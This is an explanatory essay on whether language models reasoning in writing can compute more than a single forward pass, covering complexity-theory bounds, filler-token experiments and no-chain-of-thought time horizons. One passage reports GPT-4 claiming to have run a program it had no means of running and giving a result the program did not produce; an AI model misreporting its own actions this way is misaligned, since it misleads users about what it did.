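# Can a language model's characters solve problems that the network cannot solve in one pass?

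## What are the network, the single pass and the character?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by computing which words are likely to follow. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do software agents that write code or search the web for hours. The network runs once for each word or piece of a word, and each run is called a pass. Thousands of passes in a row can produce a long proof, or an argument between two invented characters who correct each other's mistakes. Whether a character can solve a problem that is too hard for any single pass depends on how the passes connect.

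### From a text to its next token

The pieces of text are called tokens, and can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the network as predicting which tokens are most likely to come next in a given sequence, assuming the sequence comes from the same source as the mass of public text on the internet. The network computes P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁…wₙ), the probability of each possible next token given the n tokens so far.

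The network's computation depends on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Training gradually changes the weights until its predictions fit a huge body of text. A network with only this training is called a base model. Companies usually train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, so that it behaves like a helpful assistant. The weights then stay fixed in ordinary use.

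A forward pass, or single pass, is one run of the text through the network. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and sends the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, every position takes in information from the positions before it and transforms the result for the next layer. After the last layer, the network turns the numbers at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The number of layers is the same for every text, so a longer text adds calculations that can run in parallel but does not lengthen the chain of calculations in which each needs the result of the one before.

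A forward pass yields probabilities and no text. To get text, a program around the network draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the network again. This is the sampling loop. Suppose the text so far is "The old sailor opened the". With invented numbers, four turns of the loop might go like this:

| Pass | Text going in | Some likely next tokens | Token drawn |
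| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The old sailor opened the | letter 30%, door 25%, bottle 10% | letter |
| 2 | The old sailor opened the letter | and 40%, with 15%, from 10% | and |
| 3 | The old sailor opened the letter and | read 35%, began 15%, wept 3% | wept |
| 4 | The old sailor opened the letter and wept | full stop 60%, comma 10% | full stop |

Had the first draw come out as "bottle", every later pass would have read "bottle" and the story would have gone elsewhere. The text is the only memory that the loop has. (In practice programs store intermediate results of earlier passes to save time, but the same text would produce the same results again.)

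The network uses one pass for each token, however hard the token is to predict. *LLMs and computation complexity*, a forum post from the time of OpenAI's GPT-4, illustrates this with two blanks to fill in. The first is the last word of "The richest country in North America is the United States of ___". The second is the result of applying SHA-1, a standard procedure that scrambles a text into a code of fixed length, to "abc123" 500 times over. The network gets one pass for each blank, although the second requires 500 rounds of scrambling, each starting from the result of the one before. For a given network, some number of rounds will be too many for one pass. The post goes too far in concluding that no language model could ever fill the second blank. As readers pointed out in the comments, a larger network does more in a pass, and nothing in principle rules out one large enough for 500 rounds.

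### The rule and the characters

Much of the text that networks learn from is people speaking, in novels, interviews, screenplays and forum threads. To continue a conversation plausibly, a network must produce what the next speaker would plausibly say. Shanahan and colleagues explain that a program can turn such a network into a chatbot just by placing a short script before the user's first message. The script introduces a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue, and the network continues it. The assistant is then a character, meaning a speaker whose words the model produces. Alexander (2023), in *Janus' simulators*, took the same view of assistants that have had further training, and held that what they report about themselves is part of the role they play.

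The terms for this distinction come from the pseudonymous writer janus, who in 2022 distinguished the *simulator* from its *simulacra*. The simulator is the trained model, seen as a rule for continuing text. A simulacrum is something the model simulates by applying that rule, such as the sailor above or the default assistant.

janus explained the difference through the laws of physics and a person taking a test. The laws of physics govern every movement of a student's pen. Yet when the student fails, nobody concludes that the laws of physics have not mastered the course material, and at the next desk the same laws may be carrying another student to full marks. Knowledge of the course belongs to the student, a particular arrangement of matter. In the same way, a wrong answer from a language model is in the first place a fact about one character under one prompt. The comparison is about the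 growing text and leaves open what happens inside a pass. Nobody has to suppose a miniature student somewhere in the layers.

If that is right, claims about what a model can do need careful reading. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) takes "large language models can" do something to mean that someone has found an entity based on the model that can do it, and "cannot" to mean only that people have looked for one and not yet found it.

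Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, made an early measurement of how much the choice of character matters, using French-to-English translation with two sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020. They scored the results with BLEU, which compares a translation with a human one on a scale up to 100. On the larger version, OpenAI's own prompt without worked examples scored 18.7 in their tests. A prompt announcing that a "masterful French translator" was about to translate the phrase flawlessly scored 32.9, and a prompt with just the names of the two languages, each followed by a colon, scored 33.3. On the smaller version, the translator prompt scored higher than the one with just the language names, 26.5 to 23.5. Under OpenAI's prompt, the model often wrote another French sentence instead of attempting a translation. So most of the gain probably came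 from making the task clear, and a character is one way of doing that. These results give no evidence that the character added any knowledge of French that was not already in the weights.

A character can also seem to have something in mind when it does not. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object will answer yes-or-no questions about it quite consistently. But if the player gives up, reads the answer and has the program generate that last reply again, it sometimes names a different object that fits all the earlier answers just as well. The chatbot had never settled on one object, and several were still compatible with the text. In a footnote, they suggest letting the chatbot record its object at the start in a monologue hidden from the player. Every later pass then reads the same word, so the character does have a particular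 object in mind.

### Two upper bounds

janus wrote that a predictive model can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of skill, "bounded above but not below by the model's power". The lack of a lower bound is easy to accept, since a strong model can write a foolish character's lines. The upper bound is less clear, because "power" could mean several things.

In *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* (2023), Roger Dearnaley wrote that the computational capacity of the simulated agents is "bounded above by the forward-pass computational capacity of the LLM". ("FOOM" is slang for an AI improving itself at runaway speed.) On this reading, a character can be no more capable than the network is in a single pass.

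But janus had also complained that people who test language models with closed questions overlook what the same essay called the "implicit time dimension". The network's output has the same form as its input, so one can apply the network to its own output repeatedly, and a process can continue over pages of text. janus thought the model was most powerful when it wrote text that would lead it to a correct answer later.

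The two limits come apart as soon as a character may write things down. Take an imaginary network that can square a number once in a pass and no more, and ask it to start from 3 and square three times. If the very next token has to be the answer, the network fails, because it would need three squarings in a row and has room for one. Now let the character work on paper, and for simplicity count each number as one token. The first pass reads 3 and writes 9. The second reads 9 and writes 81, and the third reads 81 and writes 6,561, which is correct. In general, if a pass has room for L steps in a row, T passes that read one another's output have room for up to L × T. What one pass hands to the next has to fit into the tokens it writes, so the gain is largest where intermediate results are easy to put in words or figures. (Complexity theorists have since made the comparison exact.)

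Dearnaley's bound holds almost by definition for the next token, but it is false, even for the imaginary network, as a limit on everything a character can work out over a long text. He seems to have accepted this. In the discussion under his essay, he agreed that in an agent built from a model, a memory and critics, the model corresponds to what psychologists call System 1, which is fast, intuitive thinking. People can work out more in an afternoon with a pencil than in their first thought.

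Reynolds and McDonell made nearly the same comparison in 2021. They observed that a question that forces the verdict into the first token confines the computation to a single pass, like an exam without scratch paper. *LLMs and computation complexity* reports an informal test in which GPT-4 was asked to multiply a three-by-three matrix by itself. When allowed to write out the steps, GPT-4 went through the textbook method entry by entry. When told to give only the result, it produced a matrix of the right shape, with numbers of about the right length, but every number was wrong. Other models have long overtaken GPT-4, but both attempts used the same weights and differed only in whether the model could write out the steps.

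Letting a model write out its working doesn't guarantee a right answer, though. In one of Reynolds and McDonell's samples, GPT-3 is given f(x) = x·x, asked for f(f(3)) and told to split the problem into steps. In the first line, it multiplies three threes and gets 27. In the second, it correctly finds that f(3) is 9, but then gives 27 again. The right answer is 81. The same paper warns that once a model has written down a verdict, further reasoning tends only to rationalize it, and this sample fits that warning fairly well.

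"The model's power" is ambiguous because people use "the model" for at least four things: the weights, which compute nothing until someone runs them, the single pass, the sampling loop, and the whole deployed system. The deployed system includes a scaffold, a program that chooses the model's prompts, combines its outputs and controls which tools it may use. Shanahan and colleagues count the sampling loop as part of the simulator, and they put the simulator's capacity at no less than the sum of the capacities of all its characters, so no character could exceed it. If "the model" means a single pass, however, any character that can write out intermediate steps might exceed it. Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models, and they warned that the line between the simulator and its characters may start to break down after further training.

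It can be hard to tell the loop from the deployed system from outside, because a character can say it is using a computer when no scaffold has supplied one. In another of the GPT-4 trials in *LLMs and computation complexity*, GPT-4 had to pick four numbers from a list that added up to a target. It wrote a program, claimed to have run it, and gave four numbers that did add up to the target, though it had no means of running anything. When run later, the program found a different set, which had only one number in common with GPT-4's answer.

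### Four ways to use more than one pass

People discovered the value of written steps largely by talking to characters. In 2020, hobbyists were leading GPT-3 through arithmetic in staged dialogues, some in the text adventure game AI Dungeon. Reynolds and McDonell built on their results. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) made written steps a standard technique by putting a few worked examples, with their intermediate reasoning, before the question. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes a version that uses no examples and only adds the words "Let's think step by step".

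In written reasoning, or chain of thought, the model writes intermediate steps and reads them back before it answers. Sampling and voting runs the loop many times on the same question and keeps the most common answer, or one that passes a check. With several characters, a scaffold gives copies of one model different roles, such as solver and sceptic, and the copies read and revise one another's work. In long runs with tools, a character works for hours, searching and writing and running programs. The results of each action are added to the text that the next pass reads.

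## What can written reasoning compute that a single pass cannot?

Written reasoning gives a model extra steps, which only matter if a problem needs them. Many long calculations have shortcuts. Adding a thousand numbers one at a time takes 999 additions, but a roomful of people could add the numbers in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and finish in ten rounds. To show that written reasoning can solve problems that a single pass cannot, one has to find problems with no shortcut short enough to fit in a single pass. Complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or hardware a problem requires, offers good candidates, but for most of them nobody has proved that no such shortcut exists.

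### A single pass as a shallow circuit

In this theory, a circuit is a diagram of simple gates joined by wires that only run forward. Each gate takes bits as input and outputs one bit. A NOT gate flips its input. An AND gate outputs 1 when all its inputs are 1, an OR gate when at least one is, and a majority gate when more than half are. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that do not depend on one another can work at the same time, so depth measures how long the circuit takes to produce its answer.

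A circuit handles inputs of only one length, so theorists study families with one circuit for each length n and ask how size and depth grow with n. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such a family can solve with constant depth and polynomial size, using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates with any number of inputs. Constant depth means the depth is the same for ten bits as for ten million. Polynomial size means the number of gates stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³.

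These circuits can add n numbers, and they can multiply or divide numbers with n digits, although the school methods for long multiplication and division go through the digits one by one. The majority gate makes this possible because it in effect counts in a single step. Without it, in the smaller class AC⁰, a circuit family cannot compute whether a long string of bits has an odd or an even number of ones.

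Almost all large language models are transformers, networks whose layers combine information across positions through attention. In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain why a single pass through a transformer stays within TC⁰. For each position, attention scores every position visible from it, turns the scores into weights, and takes the weighted average of those positions' numbers. The layer then does a small fixed calculation at each position. Averaging requires only addition and division, which majority gates can do at constant depth if the numbers are not too long. A constant-depth circuit can therefore compute one layer, and also a stack of L layers, because L does not grow with the length of the text.

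The argument assumes that the network stores each number with about log n bits, which is enough to record a position in a text of length n. With unlimited precision, a single pass could compute much more, but no real computer has that. The bound is tight, because Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that for every TC⁰ problem, some transformer can solve it in one pass, provided the list of numbers at each position can grow with the length of the text.

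### Five objects and a list of swaps

Put five objects, A to E, in a row. Swap the objects in two of the places, then in two others, and so on down a list. Which object ends up in first place? With five swaps, and the order written out after each, the working looks like this:

| Swap | Order afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| (start) | A B C D E |
| places 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| places 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
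| places 3 and 4 | B E D C A |
| places 1 and 5 | A E D C B |
| places 2 and 3 | A D E C B |

The answer is A. Suppose a character writes these rows, one letter per token. To write the letter for a given place, a pass has to find the next swap on the list and check whether it involves that place. If it doesn't, the pass copies the letter from the same place in the row above. If it does, the pass copies the letter from the other place in the swap. This small task is the same at the third swap as at the three-thousandth, and each swap adds just five tokens to the chain.

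Without the rows, the network needs a shortcut. The shortcut must account for the order of the swaps, so counting them isn't enough. Starting from A B C, swapping places 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 gives B C A, while the same swaps in reverse order give C A B. Combining neighbouring swaps in pairs works, because each pair amounts to a single rearrangement that the network can work out without knowing where any object is at that moment. These rearrangements can be paired in the same way, so a thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty. The number of rounds still grows with the list, so a fixed stack of layers will eventually be too short.

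Problems that yield to this kind of halving belong to a class called NC¹, which allows a depth proportional to log n and gates with at most two inputs. As Li and colleagues explain, David Barrington proved in 1986 that the five-object problem is as hard as anything in NC¹, in the sense that constant-depth circuits can translate every other NC¹ problem into it. If any constant-depth family with majority gates solved it, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Most complexity theorists believe they are different. (Five is the smallest number for which this works. Rearrangements of four objects or fewer break down into a fixed number of counting problems.)

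Li and colleagues also tested small transformers on the problem, using arbitrary rearrangements of the five objects instead of plain swaps. They trained a separate network from scratch for each list length, on practically unlimited made-up examples. When the network had to answer immediately, its accuracy was mostly around 20%, no better than guessing among five objects. When it learned to write out the order after each rearrangement, it solved the task well, even though they counted a chain as correct only if every token was right.

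A third version of the experiment tested whether the written orders helped by giving the network more to learn from, rather than by allowing extra passes. In this version, training gave the network the correct intermediate order at every position, but the network could not read its own earlier results back. It still did poorly. On a different task, adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 7, shallow networks trained in this third way did fine on lists of moderate length. Remainders are a counting problem and lie in TC⁰, so this is roughly what the theory predicts.

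### How the gain depends on the length of the chain

A few written tokens turn out to be worth very little. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer can do if it writes t(n) tokens before answering a question of length n. They compared it with a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, which moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. Write CoT(t(n)) for the problems that some transformer can solve with t(n) tokens, and TIME(t(n)) for those that some Turing machine can solve in a number of steps proportional to t(n). Then, ignoring logarithmic factors on the right,

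TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²).

The left half means that one token can simulate one step of the machine. The right half contains squares because each new token can depend on all the text before it, so the time needed to simulate the transformer grows with the square of the text's length. The results for particular lengths are as follows.

| Tokens written | If n = 1,000 | What some transformer can solve |
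| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | problems in TC⁰ only |
| about log n | 10 | at most problems that need memory of size log n; by a later proof, still only TC⁰ |
| about n | 1,000 | all regular languages, including the swap problem |
| about n² | 1,000,000 | also whether a route exists between two points in a map of one-way streets |
| any fixed power of n | 1,000,000,000 for n³ | exactly the class P |

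A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise by reading from left to right. The swap problem is of this type because five objects have only 120 possible orders, so the machine needs only one state for each order. P is the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. It is the usual formal definition of what computers can solve efficiently.

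Merrill and Sabharwal had found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of tokens helps, and Li and colleagues explained why there might be none. Suppose the network may write ten tokens, each a 0 or a 1, which gives 1,024 possible sequences. A wide, shallow circuit can check all of them in parallel, testing whether each token is the one the network would have written at that point, and take its answer from the only sequence that passes. This circuit is larger but hardly any deeper, so a single pass of a bigger network could do whatever the ten tokens make possible. With a thousand tokens there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, too many to check this way. Running many short chains in parallel doesn't help much in replacing a long one either, because it adds no sequential steps.

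The match with P also limits what written reasoning can compute. Each pass takes polynomial time, so a polynomial number of passes does too. No character can therefore write a chain of polynomial length that solves every instance of a problem outside P. Merrill and Sabharwal also remark that running a large transformer a polynomial number of times would probably be infeasible in practice.

The same inequalities also set a minimum length for the chain. If a problem takes a Turing machine at least n⁴ steps, the transformer needs at least on the order of n² tokens, up to logarithmic factors. Context-free languages include strings of properly nested brackets and the grammars of most programming languages. A chain of linear length cannot recognise all of them unless somebody finds a way to parse them in roughly n² steps. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite 2025 work by Bavandpour, Huang, Rofin and Hahn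 that gives sharper bounds for a range of standard algorithmic tasks. Those bounds apply to a simplified form of attention that uses only the highest-scoring positions.

### Tokens as gates and as memory

Li and colleagues proved a very similar result for circuits. If a circuit with T gates solves a problem, a transformer of constant depth can solve it by writing about T tokens, each the output of one gate. For example, a small circuit with two inputs might use a NOT gate to flip the first input and an AND gate to combine the result with the second. If the inputs are 0 and 1, the network first writes 1, the flipped first input. In the next pass, it looks up that 1 and the second input, also 1, and writes 1 again. To compute any gate, a pass only needs to fetch one or two bits from the text and apply one simple rule.

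The number of tokens the model must write does not depend on the depth of the original circuit. Within a pass, a result that took twenty layers to compute can be used only from layer twenty-one onward. Once the model writes that result as a token, the next pass receives it at the first layer and can use every layer to build on it. Li and colleagues say that writing the token back "resets" the depth to zero. This works only if the token carries the result, which is how they explain the finding in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that a model told to write only a row of dots did no better than one that answered directly.

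This proof stores the circuit's wiring in the numbers that the network uses to tell positions apart. The numbers at each position encode the type of the next gate and the locations of its two inputs. The program is therefore built in by hand, and each input length needs a separate network. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof uses one network for all lengths, but that network has to keep track of a Turing machine's tape, which can grow far beyond what fits into the numbers at one position.

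The solution is to record the machine's steps instead of storing its tape. Each token records one step: the state the machine entered, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. Suppose the machine starts at square 0, writes x and moves right, writes y and moves right, then writes z and moves left. To find the symbol now in front of the machine, a pass adds up the moves, +1 +1 −1, and gets square 1. It then finds the most recent step taken at square 1, which is the second, and reads the symbol written in that step, y. Because the text contains every step so far, each pass can reconstruct the one square of the tape that it needs.

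Adding up the moves is difficult because attention produces averages, not sums. After i moves, the network has the square's number x only as x/i, so the same square is represented differently at different times. In this example, square 1 was 1/1 after the first move and is 1/3 now, after the third. The network can fix this by also carrying 1/i. The pair (x/i, 1/i) points in the same direction as (x, 1) for every i, and transformers already contain a normalisation step that can keep a vector's direction and discard its length. Merrill and Sabharwal define φ(x, y) as the vector (x, y, −x, −y) scaled to length 1. The inner product of two such vectors is 1 exactly when they belong to the same square, so attention can pick out the steps at that square.

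Their network is slightly idealised. Its attention divides weight equally among the best-scoring positions and gives the rest none, whereas real transformers give every position at least a little. They also apply normalisation to selected parts of the numbers, which is not the usual design. These differences probably don't matter much for the general point. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that Jiang, Hahn and colleagues proved in 2026 that transformers with ordinary attention can also imitate any Turing machine, if there is no limit on how much they write.

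None of these constructions contains a character, since their tokens are gate values and tape moves. When a character says "now B is in first place," the line helps the computation for the same reason a bare row of letters would, because later passes can read the fact and build on it. The theorems are about the sampling loop, so they apply to a character only to the extent that its lines record intermediate results in this way.

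### Conjectures, finite inputs and training

Nobody has proved that a single pass must fail at the swap problem. Such a proof would depend on TC⁰ being smaller than NC¹, and Kolaitis and Sengupta noted in August 2026 that even whether TC⁰ equals P is an open question. If they were equal, a wide enough transformer could do in one pass whatever a polynomially long chain can do.

AI systems settled several famous questions in complexity theory that autumn, but apparently not whether TC⁰ differs from NC¹. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the website of the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, covers OpenAI's results up to 7 October and lists no separation of the two classes. In November, Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof provides no technique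 for separating the traditional classes. Theorists' beliefs are sometimes wrong, however. OpenAI and Anthropic also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long hard search problems take. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the refutation lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that the proof of VP ≠ VNP raised it to 96%. I think most theorists would agree that TC⁰ and NC¹ are still much more likely to differ than to be equal.

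We can prove, without relying on a conjecture, that written reasoning adds something to real networks, although the example is less exciting than the swaps. These networks store numbers with 16 or 32 bits however long the text is, and Li and colleagues showed that with a fixed number of bits a single pass stays within AC⁰, the class without majority gates. AC⁰ circuits provably cannot tell whether a long string of bits has an odd or even number of 1s. A character can do so by going along the string and writing "odd" or "even" after each bit.

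These theorems concern inputs that grow without limit. For any particular length, some network is large enough to answer every question in one pass, if only by storing all the answers. Real inputs have a maximum length, set by the context window, which is the longest text a model can take in. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example. Even if every token were a swap, eighteen rounds of pairing would be enough. A network with a few dozen layers might have room for that, so the theorems do not rule out a single pass that handles every swap list a user could paste in. They also don't establish the length at which a given network starts to fail. Tasks without a pairing shortcut need much more depth. If each round depends on the full result of the one before, as with the 500 applications of SHA-1, the depth presumably has to grow in step with the number of rounds.

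Training is the other large gap between the theorems and actual models. The positive results show that suitable weights exist, but in the proofs people choose them by hand for each problem. The results don't establish whether training on ordinary text would find similar weights. The experiments with five objects show that small networks can learn the method, but from chains that people had designed for the purpose. The negative results apply more directly to trained models, because the TC⁰ bound holds for every setting of the weights. If the conjecture is true, any fixed transformer, however well trained, will get some long enough swap list wrong when it has to answer in a single pass.

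The proofs also assume that every token is right. A longer chain lets a model do more computation, but it also gives the model more chances to make a mistake. A model that gets each swap right 99.9% of the time and cannot correct itself has only about a 37% chance of completing a thousand swaps without a mistake.

### Serial steps without words

A network can also run extra steps in sequence without writing anything. A looped transformer feeds the last layer's output back into the first layer and runs the whole stack again over the same text. A related design called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", feeds the final list of numbers from one pass into the next in place of a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) compares both designs with written reasoning.

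A calculation can be drawn as a diagram in which each result depends on some earlier ones. Written reasoning works through the results one at a time, so the number of tokens grows with the size of the diagram. A looped network can compute all the results at one level at once, so its number of loops grows only with the number of levels. For a thousand swaps, the looped network could finish in about ten loops by using the pairing method, while the character in the example above would write a thousand rows.

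More generally, Xu and Sato proved that with a number of loops proportional to (log n)ᵏ, for any whole number k, hidden reasoning solves exactly the problems in TCᵏ, which is defined like TC⁰ except that circuit depth may grow as (log n)ᵏ. Written reasoning with the same number of tokens stays within TCᵏ⁻¹, because the guessing trick from before collapses each block of log n tokens into a circuit of constant depth. So if a problem has no fast parallel method, a written chain for it must be longer than any fixed power of log n. A likely example is working out the output of an arbitrary circuit from its wiring diagram.

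The looped network is faster, but in these proofs it has to hold a whole level of the diagram at once. Its width therefore grows with the calculation, while the network that writes tokens can stay small. Each loop also recomputes every position in the text, whereas a program can store most of the work done for each written token and reuse it. Xu and Sato still think comparing loops with tokens is fair if the concern is waiting time, because looping makes better use of parallel hardware.

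Xu and Sato also report a 2025 proof by Saunshi and colleagues that a looped transformer can do whatever written reasoning does in the same number of steps, as long as neither uses randomness. Written reasoning that does use randomness has an advantage in estimating how many solutions a set of constraints has. Counting them exactly is often infeasible, but for some such problems a randomised method can approximate the count to any desired accuracy in polynomial time. The sampling loop can carry out such a method because it draws tokens at random, and Xu and Sato show that in some cases hidden reasoning without randomness cannot match it. The advantage seems to come from the random draws rather than the words, so a looped network with its own source of random numbers might well do equally well.

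A looped network could therefore track all five objects to the end of the list and then have a character state the right order, without any character having written out the steps. In an ordinary transformer, however, tokens are the only new information that one pass leaves for the next, so a character can solve problems that need more than one pass only by writing.

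## How much do current models solve without writing anything down?

Most questions people ask a model are short, and a network with many layers may be able to answer many of them in one pass. To find out how many, researchers take questions that a model would normally reason about and make it answer immediately. Greenblatt (2025) did this in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, testing Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, on 907 fairly easy problems from school mathematics competitions. Greenblatt prompted the model to give only a number and started its reply with "Answer:", which left no room for working. The model got 45% of the problems right, compared with 91% when it could first reason for up to 12,000 tokens. Some of the remaining misses are probably errors in the answer key.

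Without writing anything down, the model can solve some problems that most people would work out on paper. One is to count the ways that police could handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The answer is 7 × 5 × 3 = 105, because the first tentacle has seven possible partners, the next free one has five, and the next has three. The model got this right when the prompt repeated the problem five times, which helps for reasons discussed below. Under the same conditions, it failed to count the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11, of which there are eight.

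Greenblatt had to assemble a new set of problems because Opus 4.5 seemed to have memorised the answers to the well-known ones. It scored 80–90% on those without any reasoning, and did as well on the hard problems as on the easy ones. On the new set, accuracy fell steadily as the problems got harder.

### Three minutes of human work

The percentage of problems a model solves depends on how hard the problems are, so it is hard to compare across subjects or years. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) converted such scores into human working time. ("No-CoT" means without a chain of thought.) They tested 14 models, from OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to its GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. The benchmarks covered mathematics, coding, general knowledge, tool use and some skills that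 matter for safety, such as decoding hidden messages. For each benchmark, they wrote a prompt and restricted the output format so that the model could not write any reasoning before its answer.

The team then needed to know how long each question takes a person with a calculator, paper and pencil but no language model. Some benchmarks came with measured times, and for others the team ran small trials. For the rest, it used another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to estimate the times, giving it examples of measured ones.

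As a check, they measured difficulty without reference to people. They gave o3-mini, an older OpenAI model that reasons in writing, each question eight times and counted the tokens in its shortest successful attempt. They dropped questions that it failed all eight times. They report that models answering immediately rarely solve a question that o3-mini cannot solve with reasoning.

The result for each model is a time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. To find it, Ward and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of human time. One can write the curve as

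P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵃ),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and a measures how quickly success falls off as questions get longer. At t = h the fraction is one half. Suppose h is 3 minutes and a is 0.5. Then the model solves two thirds of the questions that take a person 45 seconds, and still solves one third of those that take 12 minutes. A horizon of three minutes is therefore compatible with plenty of failures on quick questions and plenty of successes on slow ones.

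GPT-5.5 has an estimated horizon of about three minutes, with a 95% interval from under a minute to about an hour. Three minutes corresponds to about 1,500 of o3-mini's reasoning tokens. Since 2019, the horizon has doubled every 373 days, with a 95% interval from 167 to 691 days. Measured in o3-mini's tokens, it has doubled every 437 days, with a narrower interval of 341 to 571. Ward and colleagues computed the intervals for the doubling times by repeating the calculation 10,000 times on random resamples of the benchmarks, questions and runs. The trend held when they left out any one model or used only questions with measured human times. Doubling times for separate subjects ranged from 246 to 387 days.

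### A slower trend than for long tasks

Models that can reason in writing have improved faster than models that must answer at once. Ward and colleagues compare their result with one from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Kwa and colleagues at METR found a doubling time of 182 days on software tasks where models could write and act freely. That is a sixteenfold increase over two years, compared with a fourfold increase for answering at once. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) puts the doubling time on METR's tasks at about 185 days in 2024 and about 135 days in 2025.

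The two trends separate after GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Ward and colleagues conclude that most of the gains since then have come from reasoning in text rather than from more reasoning within a pass. This fits the timing of models trained specifically to reason in writing, which companies began selling in 2024.

Still, the comparison is weak evidence of how much of the progress came from writing. The figure of 182 days lies inside the interval of 167 to 691, so the two rates could be the same. The tasks also differ. In METR's tests, a model can run its programs, read the error messages and try again, and companies have put great effort into training models to write software. Some of the faster growth may come from the tools and that training rather than from better written reasoning.

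The three-minute estimate may also be too low. Models trained to reason first rarely have to answer in one word, and Ward and colleagues think the unfamiliar format may depress their scores. If the effect is larger for newer models, which have had the most training of that kind, it would also make the trend look slower. On the other hand, the estimate may be too high because some of the benchmarks include factual recall questions, which a network can answer from memory without reasoning. Where Opus 4.7 supplied the human times, the horizon in minutes also depends partly on that model's guess at how long people take.

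Greenblatt's comparison avoids most of these difficulties because it used the same weights and problems in both conditions. The increase from 45% to 91% is good evidence that writing helps a lot, at least for school mathematics.

### What meaningless tokens add

Models can also do better with extra tokens that have no content. After each problem, Greenblatt added the line "Filler:" followed by the numbers from 1 to 300, and still required an immediate answer. Opus 4.5's score rose from 45% to 51%. Three hundred words of dummy Latin helped as much, and rows of dots helped nearly as much. Printing the problem five times instead of once also brought the score to 51%.

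The filler tokens themselves improve the score. One reader suspected that they only signalled that the problem deserved a serious effort, so Greenblatt tested the announcement and the filler separately. When he announced filler in the prompt but left it out, the score stayed at 46%. When he supplied filler without announcing it, the score was 50%.

To see how they can, take an arithmetic problem of the kind that Greenblatt generated for a second test:

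(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68))

The double slash means "divide and round down". Someone working from the inside out gets −805, then −27, 1,836, −1,901 and 2,034. Each result depends on the one before. Only the first bracket, which comes to 133, can be worked out separately.

Three hundred filler tokens after the problem give the network three hundred more positions at which to work on it. One position could handle the 133. Others could work on 35 × 23 by computing 30 × 20, 30 × 3, 5 × 20 and 5 × 3 independently. The position that produces the answer can then combine the results.

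However, the extra positions do not lengthen the chain of dependent steps. A filler token cannot carry −805 back to the first layer, as a written result would, because the token was fixed before the network started. It remains "57" whatever the network computes at that position. The network still produces its answer in a single pass, which filler makes wider but not deeper. Any fixed polynomial amount of filler leaves the network within the complexity class TC⁰.

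Greenblatt's results show that the extra width can help even with problems that are mostly sequential. On the generated arithmetic, counting to 100 raised Opus 4.5's score from 47% to 59%, and printing the problem ten times raised it from 46% to 60%. Nobody has yet shown what the network does at the extra positions. Greenblatt points out that the gain on the competition problems could come entirely from better arithmetic, because many of those problems end in a calculation.

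This ability is fairly recent. In the chain-of-thought experiments of 2022, rows of dots brought no gain. In 2024, *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, by Pfau and colleagues, showed that a model can learn to use filler, but the model needed special training on a narrow algorithmic task. In Greenblatt's tests, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o gained nothing measurable from filler or repetition. The earliest model to benefit was Claude 3 Opus, also from 2024, apparently with only its ordinary training. Repetition raised its score on the competition problems from 19% to 22%.

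The gains are also small and somewhat inconsistent. Adding more filler eventually stops helping, and Opus 4.5 did worse on the arithmetic after counting to 1,000 than after counting to 100. Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 53% to 32% on the arithmetic with filler, but rose to 68% with repetition. Greenblatt estimates that, for models able to use it, repetition lengthens the time horizon on the competition problems by a factor of about 1.3.

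### Chains of remembered facts

Recalling facts is a good test of sequential steps because a model may need one fact to find the next. One of Greenblatt's examples is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Both facts are easy to find in books, but few texts put them together, so a model that answers correctly probably combined them itself.

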